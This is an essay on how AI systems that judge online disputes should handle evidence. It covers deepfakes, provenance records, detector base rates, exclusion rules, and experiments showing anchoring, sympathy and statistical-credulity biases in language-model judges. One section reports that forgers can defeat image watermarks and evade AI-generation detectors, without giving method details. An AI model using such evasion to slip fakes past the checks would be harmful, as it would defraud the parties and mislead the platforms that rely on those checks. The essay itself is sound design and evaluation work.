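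An operator can measure how well its own system tells genuine exhibits from fakes. The test set should mix genuine exhibits with fakes from current generators, all compressed in the same way as real submissions. The operator should count accepted fakes and rejected genuine exhibits separately for each medium, because a system that accepts fake photos needs a different remedy from one that rejects real videos. The stakes are higher than with a juror, who affects only one case when fooled, because a method of faking that fools an AI judge may work in every case the system hears until someone notices.

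### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

The participants' readiness to reject real videos points to the opposite danger. Once people know that AI can fake a recording, a guilty party can call a real one fake. Lawyers call this tactic the deepfake defence, and its benefit to dishonest people is known as the liar's dividend. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports that defence lawyers have begun to use the tactic.

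The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, addressed both dangers in guidance on digital evidence released on October 20, 2026. The guidance includes checklists for judges (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). It is not binding and creates no new law, according to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026). Under the guidance, judges should look at the rest of the evidence rather than accept a claim of fakery merely because deepfake technology exists or dismiss the claim out of hand. One of its examples is R. v. Medow, a 2025 Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

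American courts have taken much the same approach. In the Iowa case, the defence lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had nothing to suggest that anyone had altered this video, and the court called the argument speculation. Furman cites two older examples. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easily text messages can be faked, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In 2021 a New York court overturned a judgment for a defendant whose lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

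The likelihood ratio explains why a bare accusation should carry no weight. A seller who faces a damaging photo has much the same reason to call it fake whether or not it is. If sellers do so equally often either way, the ratio is 1 and the accusation changes nothing. But a specific reason, such as a timestamp from before the delivery, deserves attention because sellers can seldom point to one unless something is wrong with the photo or the phone's clock.

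It is difficult to decide how specific a challenge must be. The federal draft requires enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would require only a specific, articulable reason to believe that AI generated or materially altered the item. The party offering it would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. Their version suits AI judges better, since the parties often have no lawyer or expert, and checking a file costs the operator little. The word "materially" also protects a buyer who used a phone's AI tool to brighten a dark photo. Making challenges easier also makes them more common, and an operator whose sellers challenge every photo may have to tighten the test.

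### What the camera photo is worth

The photo in the camera dispute shows how cheap forgery changes the value of evidence. Suppose that 90 percent of buyers with an honest claim can supply such a photo. (All the figures in this example are invented.) When faking one takes skill and hours of work, perhaps 5 percent of buyers with a false claim manage it. The likelihood ratio is

0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18

If the claim was as likely true as false beforehand, the photo raises it to about 95 percent. Now suppose that an image generator allows 60 percent of false claimants to supply a photo:

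0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5

The same photo now raises the probability of the claim from 50 to only 60 percent. It may look as convincing as before, but it proves less because more people can now produce one like it. An AI judge that learned from older cases how much photos prove will therefore overrate them.

A provenance record can restore some of the lost value by giving a tamper-evident account of where a file came from and how it was changed. In the leading open standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the record lists the file's origin, each edit and who vouches for it. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva explain that checking a record takes two steps. Software first computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compares it with the hash in the record. It then checks that the record's digital signature traces back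 to a trusted authority. Forging a signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

Suppose half of honest buyers can supply a photo with a signed record, but only 3 percent of false claimants can. Those few might stage the scene, since a signed record can prove that a particular phone took the picture at a particular time but can't prove that the buyer hadn't dropped the camera first. The ratio for a signed photo is 0.50 ÷ 0.03, or about 17. Lacking a record has a ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.5. These figures combine with those for easy forgery as follows:

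| What the buyer supplies | Honest claimants | False claimants | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo with signed record | 50% | 3% | about 17 |
| Photo without record | 40% | 57% | about 0.7 |
| No photo | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

The signed photo is a single item of evidence, so an AI judge must not multiply its ratio of 17 by the 1.5 for having a photo at all. As the middle row shows, once signed records are common, an unsigned photo counts slightly against the buyer, although most honest buyers without a record have done nothing wrong. Records are easily lost, because a screen capture, an upload to a social media platform or a deliberate deletion will separate one from its file. Some phones do not create records at all. For photos from those phones, a missing record is not evidence either way, so the ratio goes back to 1.5 if the other figures hold. An AI judge should ask which device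 took the picture before drawing any conclusion from a missing record.

Records may also favour the party with better equipment. Brinsa expects courts to rely on file histories, and observes that somebody usually owns those histories. On a shopping platform, the seller is more likely than the buyer to have good ones. The platform could reduce this advantage by giving buyers a camera in its app that signs each photo as they take it.

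The likelihood ratio for a signed record also depends on how much is at stake. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva include in their threat model an insider who compromises a signing key for less than $50,000. Nobody would spend that much to win $400, but a contractor with a large construction claim might, and so might a gang planning to use one key for thousands of refunds.

### What a detector's warning means

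An operator can run software that looks for signs of AI generation instead of asking parties to prove that a file is real. Some detectors learn the typical flaws of generated images. Others look for a watermark, a hidden signal that the generator adds to everything it makes. A watermark can identify a fake only if the forger used a generator that adds one and did not remove it. Each company runs its own watermarking system, so no single check covers them all. A moderately equipped forger can cut detection below 50 percent for three leading kinds of image watermark, according to research that Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite.

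Even an excellent detector needs careful reading. Take one that flags 99 percent of fakes and only 1 percent of genuine files. A flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 99 in favour of fakery. If 2 percent of submitted files are fake, then 10,000 files include 200 fakes and 9,800 genuine items. The detector flags 198 of the fakes and 98 of the genuine files, so a flagged file is fake with probability

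198 ÷ (198 + 98) ≈ 67 percent

One flagged file in three is genuine, so a platform that automatically rejected every flagged file would wrongly accuse 98 parties for every 10,000 files checked. The share of flagged files that are genuine depends on which files the detector checks. If the operator ran it only on files that someone had challenged for a good reason, and half of those were fake, about 99 percent of the flagged files would be fake.

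The weight of a clean result also depends on how hard forgers try to evade the detector. If the detector catches 99 percent of fakes, a clean result divides the odds of fakery by 99. If forgers learn to get half their fakes past it, a clean result only roughly halves those odds. An AI judge should therefore receive the detector's error rates on recent, deliberately disguised fakes along with its output, and both parties should see them.

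Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose a minimum likelihood ratio of 10 for meeting Rule 901, which would be far stricter than the rule itself. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 10 makes an item 91 percent likely to be genuine, whereas Rule 901 requires only that a reasonable person could put the likelihood above 50 percent. A fixed minimum also doesn't account for the starting odds, which may differ greatly between a photo from a new account and an invoice that both parties' accountants have on file.

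### Asking for origins without trusting the low threshold

The rule that a party must show where an item came from applies fully to AI judges. It prevents decisions based on items that aren't what they seem. Such errors come mainly from the parties' incentive to deceive, which is at least as strong online as in court. The rule is also easy to apply. The operator can require each party to state who made the item, when and with what device, and to upload the original file with any provenance record. If an answer is false, the other side has a specific claim to disprove.

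The low threshold for admitting evidence is poorly suited to AI systems that judge claims. When convincing forgeries were expensive, it was reasonable to admit anything a sensible juror could believe, because few items were forged and a witness's simple statement was usually true. It was also reasonable because admitted items still faced questioning by the opponent, perhaps an expert's examination, and a jury's deliberation. Image generators make convincing forgeries cheap, and deciding on documents alone removes most of the later scrutiny. A human arbitrator who signs an AI-drafted award is a weak replacement for that scrutiny, since the study found that legal training does not help people recognise fakes.

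The low threshold for admitting an exhibit serves a purpose in court because the judge screens the exhibit and the jury then weighs it. An AI system that does both jobs gains little by asking whether a reasonable fact-finder could believe a photo, because the system must itself decide how far to believe it. If one model screens exhibits for another, the operator has to make sure that the second model doesn't treat everything it receives as already proved genuine.

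How much proof of origin an operator demands should depend on the stakes and on what honest people can supply. In a dispute over a $400 camera, it may be unreasonable to ask for more than the original photo and a short account of how the buyer took it. For a disputed invoice in a large construction claim, the operator can ask for the accounting system's record and the bank's record of payment. These records come from different sources, so a forger would have to fake both and make them agree.

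## Deciding whether to exclude evidence or give it less weight

Genuine, relevant evidence can still lead to a wrong decision if the fact-finder overrates it. Now that photos are easy to forge, the buyer's photo may have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, while an AI judge that learned from older cases treats the ratio as 10. The operator can keep such photos from the judge, or admit them and try to get the judge to give them less weight.

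American trial judges face the same choice under Federal Rule 403, which lets them exclude relevant evidence when certain dangers substantially outweigh its value as proof. Unfair prejudice, confusion and misleading impressions are dangers to the jury's reasoning. The rule also covers delay and repetition. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it is likely to move jurors for a bad reason, as a gruesome photo of an undisputed injury might. Hurting one side's case isn't enough, since all good evidence does that. Because the dangers must substantially outweigh the evidence's value, the rule favors admission in close cases.

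According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore thought every item needed a "plus value" beyond bare relevance to be admitted, because jurors might exaggerate slight evidence. His critics replied that this confuses how much an item proves with the practical reasons for keeping it out. The designer of an AI judge should also keep the two separate, since the practical reasons change when software does the judging. For example, software can read a hundred repetitive exhibits in minutes, but the other party still has to answer them.

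### The argument for looking at everything

Bentham's case for free proof was that courts should find facts as people do in daily life, without artificial exclusions. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave this position mathematical support. He proved that free evidence can never lower an ideal reasoner's expected payoff. In terms of costs:

expected cost of deciding after looking ≤ expected cost of deciding without looking

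A reasoner who looks at the evidence can still make the decision it would have made without it, and changes that decision only when the evidence makes another one better.

Suppose that refusing an honest buyer causes a loss of 1 and refunding a false claim causes a loss of 3. Before the judge sees the photo, the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Refusing then has an expected loss of 0.5 and refunding has an expected loss of 1.5, so the judge refuses. Refunding is better only when the odds that the claim is true exceed 3 to 1.

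When forgery was hard, 90 percent of honest buyers and 5 percent of false claimants could supply the photo. A judge who refunds only buyers with photos has an expected cost of

(0.5 × 0.05 × 3) + (0.5 × 0.10 × 1) = 0.125

This is a quarter of the loss from deciding without photos. When forgery is easy, the photo raises the odds only to 1.5 to 1, so the ideal judge refuses everyone, and the loss is 0.5, the same as without photos. The photo no longer helps the judge, but looking at it does no harm.

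Good's result depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail in a real dispute: that the evidence takes no time or money to examine, that the judge weighs it correctly, and that the parties would bring the same evidence whatever the judge was willing to look at.

### When a misread photo is worse than none

Suppose a buyer has supplied the easily forged photo. The claim is 60 percent likely to be true, but the judge treats the ratio as 10 when it is 1.5.

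| Treatment of the photo | Odds the judge believes | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 1.5 to 1 | Refuse | 0.6 |
| Read as 10 | 10 to 1 | Refund | 1.2 |
| Excluded | 1 to 1 | Refuse | 0.6 |

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended sometimes withholding evidence from fact-finders in the 1991 article "Epistemic Paternalism", using the rules of evidence as a main example. Goldman accepted that people should use all the evidence they have, but denied that others must therefore give them all of it, because withholding some may help them reach the truth. The argument depends on the person withholding evidence knowing how the fact-finder will reason. A trial judge has to guess how a jury will reason, but the operator of an AI judge can test how the system responds to the evidence.

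Exclusion gave the right answer here partly because the rest of the evidence was evenly balanced. With the same costs and the same misreading, other cases come out differently:

| Odds from the other evidence | Right decision | Photo read as 10 | Photo excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.3 to 2 | Refuse | **Refund** | Refuse |
| 2 to 3 | Refund | Refund | **Refuse** |
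| Above 3 | Refund | Refund | Refund |

The wrong decisions are in bold. If most of a platform's disputes fall in the third row, excluding the photo does more harm than letting the judge overrate it.

Giving the photo its proper weight avoids both errors. An operator who knows the true ratio may be able to do this without asking the judge to weigh the photo, by having the judge assess the case without it and then multiplying the resulting odds by 1.5. This works only if the photo is independent of the other evidence. If a repair report relies on the same photo, the calculation counts the photo twice.

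### Evidence chosen to mislead

Another argument for exclusion is that a party can search a large file for whatever will mislead the judge and show only that. If the judge sees an item only because someone hoped to profit from it, relying on it tends to make the judge less accurate, so the judge should ignore it. Common-law courts once went further and barred people with a stake in the case from testifying.

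The argument holds for a judge who takes each item at face value. Suppose the seller submits a report that the camera passed a test before dispatch. A working camera passes 95 percent of the time, and a camera with an intermittent fault passes 50 percent of the time. If the seller tested once and would have reported either result, a pass favours the seller by

0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9

But suppose the seller ran five tests and would report a single pass if any of them succeeded. A working camera almost always passes at least once in five attempts, and a faulty one does so about 97 percent of the time. The reported pass is then only about 1.03 times as likely to come from a working camera as from a faulty one. A judge who still uses the single-test ratio of 1.9 would judge more accurately without seeing the report.

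A judge that accounts for the seller's choice of which results to report gives the report a likelihood ratio of 1.03, so considering it does no harm. Considering it may also help, because a seller who ran five tests and can't show a single pass almost certainly had a faulty camera. A judge that ignored all selected evidence would miss this.

The judge seldom knows how many tests a seller ran. The platform can ask, and it can refuse to consider any result unless the seller submits the complete log. Dale Nance defended this use of exclusion in "The Best Evidence Principle" (1988). If the tests are independent, a complete log showing five passes has a ratio of 1.9⁵, or about 25. Excluding a report with a ratio of only 1.03 may therefore lead the seller to submit much stronger evidence.

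Even an ideal judge could benefit from this rule, because it changes what evidence the parties bring. An ideal judge could also create the same incentive by giving single reports almost no weight, provided that sellers knew this. But a published rule is easier for sellers to understand than the way an AI model weighs evidence. The rule disadvantages honest sellers who tested once and kept no log.

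### Tribunals without juries

If exclusion exists only to protect untrained jurors, tribunals without jurors shouldn't need it. History gives this idea some support. The Victorian scholar James Thayer, quoted in *Bifurcation and the Law of Evidence*, called the exclusionary rules "the greatest and most remarkable offshoot of the jury". Many judges relax the rules when they sit alone.

According to *Is evidence law just for juries* (2007), Schauer's *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law* (2006) challenged the practice of exempting judges from evidence rules by arguing that judges share jurors' failings. A reply to Schauer, *On the Supposed Expertise of Judges in Evaluating Evidence*, agrees that very little research compares judges with jurors. That leaves the case for exempting judges weak, but it doesn't prove that the rules help them.

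Administrative hearings offer a partial test of whether to exclude evidence or give it less weight. A judge without a jury decides matters such as professional licences and workers' compensation. *Evidentiary Rules for Administrative Hearings* reports that nearly half of American states apply detailed rules of evidence in these hearings, while the rest largely do without. Its example is a nurse who may lose a licence because a colleague, who can't testify, wrote in an email that the nurse smelled of alcohol at work. A judge in Florida would admit the email, and a judge in Tennessee would exclude it as hearsay.

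In a survey at the 2023 conference of the administrative judges' national association, 47 percent of the judges who responded said they would rather let parties present all available evidence, and 53 percent said they would not. These judges have no jury to protect, and they are split on whether they want the rules. The survey measured only preferences, and nobody knows which group of states decides more cases correctly.

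The essay's objections to excluding evidence in these hearings don't all apply equally to AI judges. One is that people without lawyers can't cope with complicated rules. This matters less on a shopping platform, where software could apply many of the rules without waiting for a party to object. Another is that a judge who rules on whether to exclude an email has already read it, so the essay favours rules on how to weigh evidence over rules that exclude it. An AI system has the same problem if one model both screens the evidence and decides the case, but its operator can easily give the two jobs to separate models.

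### Ignoring what one has already seen

Courts often tell jurors to disregard something they have heard. "Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?" (2005), by Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski, tested whether judges can do this themselves. Judges read written cases, some containing information the law required them to ignore. They had trouble disregarding settlement demands, a privileged conversation with a lawyer, and a plaintiff's criminal record, even when they had ruled the information inadmissible themselves. They did better with a confession that police had obtained by violating the right to a lawyer. They also managed to ignore what a search had found when deciding whether the police had had good enough grounds to search. Whether judges can disregard information therefore seems to depend on what the information is.

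AI models show a similar weakness. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when the prompt included this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's marks fell the most, by 0.71 points on average.

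The models could not know that the scores were random, and a real earlier score would usually deserve some attention, so it is more telling to test whether a model can ignore the score when told to. The team tested this with GPT-4.1 on one summary, adding a warning that earlier scores must not influence its judgment. They repeated the test on 219 messages that a company's software had classified correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label as the earlier result.

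| Test of GPT-4.1 | Earlier result hidden | Earlier result shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, no warning | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Summary, with warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| Messages, no warning | 76.3% correct | 68.5% correct | −7.8 points |
| Messages, with warning | 74.4% correct | 74.4% correct | 0 |

The warning failed on the summary but worked on these messages. It worked only partly on another 222 messages, which the company's software had mislabeled. With the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7 percent of the errors when it couldn't see the wrong label and 22.5 percent when it could.

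In the summary test, the warning raised GPT-4.1's marks even when there was no earlier score to ignore. An auditor who looked only at the runs with an earlier score would see the mark rise from 3.82 to 4.04 and wrongly conclude that the warning had reduced the bias. The comparison also has to include runs with the warning but no earlier score.

When a buyer appeals a refund decision, an AI judge that sees the original decision may lean towards it while appearing to take a fresh look. Removing that decision from the file prevents this, whereas telling the judge to start afresh may not.

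### Sympathy and other irrelevant details

Much of the traditional worry about juries is that emotion will sway them. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested whether emotion also sways AI models by repeating an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a war crimes appeal. The legal question was whether someone who helps an army that commits crimes can be convicted only if they directed the help specifically at those crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and the other half received one that favoured overturning it. The materials also described the defendant either as remorseful and active in reconciliation or as mocking the tribunal. These details had no bearing on the legal question, although Posner and Saran concede that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent.

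The human judges were more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no clear effect on them. GPT-4o, which decided the appeal 100 times, responded to the precedent but not to the defendant's character. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the human judges did so about 40 percent of the time. A group of 91 law students had behaved much like GPT-4o.

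In *Silicon Formalism*, a follow-up using a more ordinary case, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated with GPT-5 an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided which of two states' laws applied to a car accident. One state capped the damages at issue at $250,000, and the other allowed the injured passenger the full $750,000. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. But GPT-5 chose the legally correct state's law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

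| Fact-finder | Swayed by sympathy in the war crimes appeal? | Followed the law in the accident case |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | Yes | 52% |
| GPT-4o | No | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | In one of two settings | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes | 50% |
| o4-mini | No | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | In reverse, in one of two settings | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 100% |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 100% |

The settings control how random a model's answers are. Posner and Saran suggest that some models missed the sympathetic details because they read summaries of the longest documents. That explanation is doubtful because the details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which even GPT-4o received in full.

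The newest models in the table resisted sympathy, but GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. When Posner and Saran changed GPT-4o's instructions from deciding the appeal as a judge to assessing the conviction as a legal scholar, the defendant's character began to affect its answers. An operator therefore has to test its own model and instructions together.

The accident case also revealed a bias that the sympathy test would have missed. The human judges applied the damages cap in 31 percent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 percent. They seem to have disliked leaving a badly injured person with a third of the full award, whoever that person was. GPT-4o and both Llama 4 models that Posner and Saran tested also tended to avoid the cap. Some of these departures may be legitimate, because the legal test in one version of the case left room for discretion, and Posner and Saran doubt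 that every departure was an error. An operator that wants the model to choose the applicable law without regard to the result can hide the amounts until the model has chosen.

Neither experiment asked the models to find facts from conflicting evidence. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (Wu, 2026) came closer with JuryBench, a set of 500 invented criminal cases. Twenty AI models played jurors with various backgrounds and political views, deciding each case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, between 68 and 86 percent of verdicts stayed the same.

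When verdicts did change, the statement often hurt the defendant. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average, and five more lenient. The average changes were small, ranging from 0.55 points more lenient to 0.59 points harsher on a 15-point severity scale. In their written reasons, some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. An operator who excluded emotional statements to prevent undeserved sympathy would be guarding against the wrong error for most of these models.

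Not all of the changed verdicts resulted from bias, however. The statements also contained explanations that could properly alter a verdict, such as a defendant's account of hiding a murder weapon to protect her family from retaliation. Some verdicts may also have changed by chance. Because the models were playing people with assigned political views, the results may not carry over to a model told to be neutral. In a real case, it would be better to remove the emotional language and keep the explanation, though rewording a party's statement could change its meaning.

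### Screening material before the judge reads it

Since a model may not be able to ignore what it has read, the dependable way to exclude something is to remove it before the model reads it, which a separate screener can do. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking*, built a system on this principle. Two AI roles pick out quotations for and against a claim, and an auditor decides what each quotation proves without seeing who chose it or what they thought it proved. Pavlíček and colleagues designed it this way because Kapetanovic and colleagues had found that a warning isn't enough.

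The system with a blinded auditor was less accurate than a simpler one. On 300 claims, it gave the right answer to between 153 and 164, depending on the models used, while a single small model that read all the evidence got 186 right. The system scored lower mainly because it gave no verdict on almost half the claims. Using its verdicts where it reached them, and the single model's elsewhere, raised the score to 195, but asking the single model five times and taking a majority vote scored 196. The experiment didn't compare a blinded auditor with an unblinded one, so the blinding itself may still have helped.

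A screener also makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 buyers submit photos, and their claims are otherwise as likely true as false. A hundred of the photos are weak, with a ratio of 1.5 that the judge reads as 10. The other 900 are strong, with a ratio of 18 that the judge reads correctly. With the costs used earlier, removing a weak photo saves 0.6, and removing a strong one adds about 0.79 because the judge then refuses a buyer who is probably honest. A screener that removes 90 of the weak photos saves 54. If it also removes 5 percent of the strong photos, that adds about 36, and the screener is still worth having. If it removes 10 percent, that adds about 71, and the operator would do better without it.

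Screening by topic is especially likely to remove good evidence. Rule 404, the federal ban on character evidence, allows evidence of past acts for some purposes, such as showing a plan or someone's identity. If the buyer attached the same photo to three earlier claims about different cameras, the photo is probably not of this one. A screener that deleted every mention of past refunds would hide the file's best evidence of fraud.

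The parties should see what the screener removed and why, so they can challenge mistakes. A person or a separate model should handle the challenge, because the judge would otherwise learn what was in the excluded item. The judge also needs an instruction not to hold a gap in the file against the party. Otherwise it may conclude that a buyer whose photo the screener removed never had one.

The operator should measure the judge's bias before excluding a kind of evidence. Dividing the judge's odds with the item by its odds without it shows how much weight the judge gives the item. If the judge moves from 50 to 91 percent, the item has multiplied its odds by about 10. The operator then needs to know how much the item should change the odds, which it might estimate from cases where a technician inspected the returned camera. If the two ratios are close, the operator has no reason to exclude the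 item on grounds of accuracy. The operator has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its instructions, because a new model may read the same photo correctly, and the old exclusion would then only hide useful evidence.

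## Testing statistical and expert-looking claims

American courts test expert evidence before the jury hears it, since people who can't follow a method may believe a conclusion simply because it looks rigorous. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) cites two experiments that found this weakness. In one, meaningless equations made non-experts rate research more highly. In the other, irrelevant neuroscience terms made bad explanations more convincing.

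Pradhan and Goley's experiments suggest that an AI judge needs this protection even though it may have far more statistical knowledge than a juror, because models often fail to apply their knowledge when several sources disagree.

### What an expert has to show

The leading American case is Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), in which two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to decide whether an expert's method is sound before the jury hears the conclusion. It suggested five questions, none of them decisive alone:

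1. Can the method be tested, and has anyone tested it?
2. Have other researchers reviewed it for publication?
3. How often does it give wrong answers?
4. Do any standards control how people apply it?
5. Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

Federal Rule 702 now requires the party offering a qualified expert to show four things. Suppose the seller in the camera dispute submits a report in which a technician concludes, from corrosion on a battery contact, that the damage happened after delivery.

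| Rule 702 requirement | Question about the technician's report |
|---|---|
| The expert's knowledge will help the fact-finder | Does dating the damage take knowledge that a layperson lacks? |
| The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | Did the technician inspect the camera or only a photo? |
| It comes from reliable principles and methods | Does anyone know how fast this corrosion grows? |
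| The opinion applies them reliably to the case | Did the technician allow for damp storage? |

The judge must find it more likely than not that each of these requirements is met, which is a higher threshold than the one for authentication. According to Furman, the committee wrote this standard into Rule 702 in 2023 because many courts had been leaving the requirements to the jury as questions of weight.

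Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part in Daubert, worried that the decision would turn judges into amateur scientists. A judge may know no more about corrosion than the jurors do. But the judge examines the expert's method separately, with help from both sides, before anyone has to consider the conclusion alongside the rest of the case.

### AI output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party may be able to avoid it by offering an AI system's output without an expert. Furman gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who ran the system but has no idea how it works. If a human expert had compared the faces, the court would have tested the expert's method.

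Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to machine output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, illustrated the distinction for the committee with phone evidence. Software that only copies a phone's contents may need no expert, but an AI tool that infers relationships from the copied messages does the kind of analysis an expert would do.

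The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it because AI output often works like expert testimony. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Department of Justice argued that the problem had not yet appeared in court, but Owens said defenders were already seeing such evidence.

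Others objected to the drafting. Many thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some found the exemption for "simple scientific instruments" vague. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) predicted that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, and other critics feared that parties would use it to avoid calling experts. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published, a witness objected to judging algorithms by standards written for human experts. The committee kept those standards because AI output often reaches court through an expert, and separate standards for AI would subject the same testimony to two different tests.

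The committee's redraft of May 2026 covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, drops the exemption for instruments and requires advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. According to the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the output unless validation studies make up for the missing explanation.

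The committee held the redraft for discussion at its October meeting instead of publishing it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away from taking effect. Law360 describes officials as moving slowly towards shelving the AI project, so there may never be a rule.

An operator can still use the redraft's ideas. A dispute over a $400 camera isn't worth hiring an expert for, so validation tests would have to be the normal proof rather than the exception. Suppose the buyer submits a chatbot's assessment that a crack in the photo is old. The explanatory note suggests asking whether anyone has tested the tool on similar material, whether someone independent has evaluated it, and whether its records allow others to reproduce the answer. A buyer who asked the chatbot ten times and submitted the one favourable reply would have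 trouble with the last question. If the buyer can't answer these questions, the AI judge should give the assessment no weight and look at the photo itself.

If the AI judge then estimates the age of the crack, it is doing an expert's work too. Rule 707 wouldn't cover that estimate, because no party offered it as evidence. The operator should therefore test the system on cracks of known age, and show the parties the estimate before the decision so they can dispute it.

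### Impossible statistics among conflicting sources

Pradhan and Goley placed six AI models in invented workplace chats. The model had to produce a single estimate of a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease from conflicting figures given by four sources: a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an analyst. The researchers varied the analyst's message. Sometimes the analyst gave only a number. In other versions the analyst described a sound method and included valid statistics, impossible statistics or none. In still others the analyst used technical jargon that didn't suit the task.

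The researchers measured how far the analyst pulled the model away from the other sources:

pull = (model's estimate − others' average) ÷ (analyst's figure − others' average)

A pull of 0 means the model's estimate matched the others' average, and a pull of 1 means it matched the analyst's figure. In one retention case, the others averaged about 82 percent and the analyst said 49 percent, with an impossibly narrow margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious but then estimated 52 to 55 percent. Even the top of that range has a pull of (55 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82), or about 0.82.

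When the analyst disagreed with all the others, describing a sound method with valid statistics raised the pull by 0.445 on average compared with giving only a number. Unsuitable jargon had little effect. Impossible statistics should have added nothing to a description of the method, but they added about 74 percent as much pull as valid ones did. For example, if valid statistics raised the pull of a description from 0.50 to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.57.

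The researchers also showed each model the analyst's claim alone and asked it to look for statistical problems. The last column below shows how often the models identified the specific flaw.

| Subject | Impossible statistic | Limit | Flaw identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95% confidence interval 0.06 points wide, from 2,400 customers | About 3.5 points | 95–100% |
| Advertising return | p-value of 0.00003, from 14 regions | At least 0.00029 | 0–23% |
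| Disease prevalence | Correlation of 0.97 between two imprecise measures | About 0.75 | 75–97%, but 20% for GPT-5.4 |

There are 3,432 ways to choose 7 of 14 regions for a campaign. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the campaign had no effect. A test that compares the actual choice of regions with all the possible choices therefore can't give a p-value below 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.00029.

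The advertising case is weak evidence that models ignore flaws they can detect, because most of them missed the flaw even when they saw the claim alone, and the analyst's message omitted the test that produced the p-value. In the retention case, where the flaw was easiest to spot, some models discounted the analyst. Claude Opus 4.5 named the analyst as the most credible source 98 percent of the time when the statistics were valid and 52 percent when the interval was impossible. The failure is clearest in the disease case, where Opus identified the inflated correlation in 96 percent of its separate reviews but still named the analyst as most credible 100 percent of the time when the same correlation appeared among the other sources.

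In the retention case, Sonnet questioned the impossible interval in 29 percent of its written reasoning, but still endorsed the analyst about half of those times.

Pradhan and Goley looked for a cause in the internal activity of two models. From that activity, they could usually distinguish valid from impossible statistics when the claim appeared alone, but hardly better than chance when it appeared with the other sources. They could still distinguish a suitable method from jargon. They suggest that models learn to trust the style of good analysis because style and quality usually go together in published writing. Published statistics are nearly always consistent, so models have few inconsistent ones to learn from. After the models had written out their reasoning, a suitable method was harder to distinguish from jargon, and valid and impossible statistics remained almost indistinguishable.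 Their tests of what drives a model's estimate skipped the written reasoning, so it remains unclear why a model would express suspicion and then trust the analyst anyway.

The researchers also told models to evaluate all sources critically, which did not help. Giving them a checklist of the kinds of flaws to look for had mixed results. The table shows the analyst's pull without and with the checklist.

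| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
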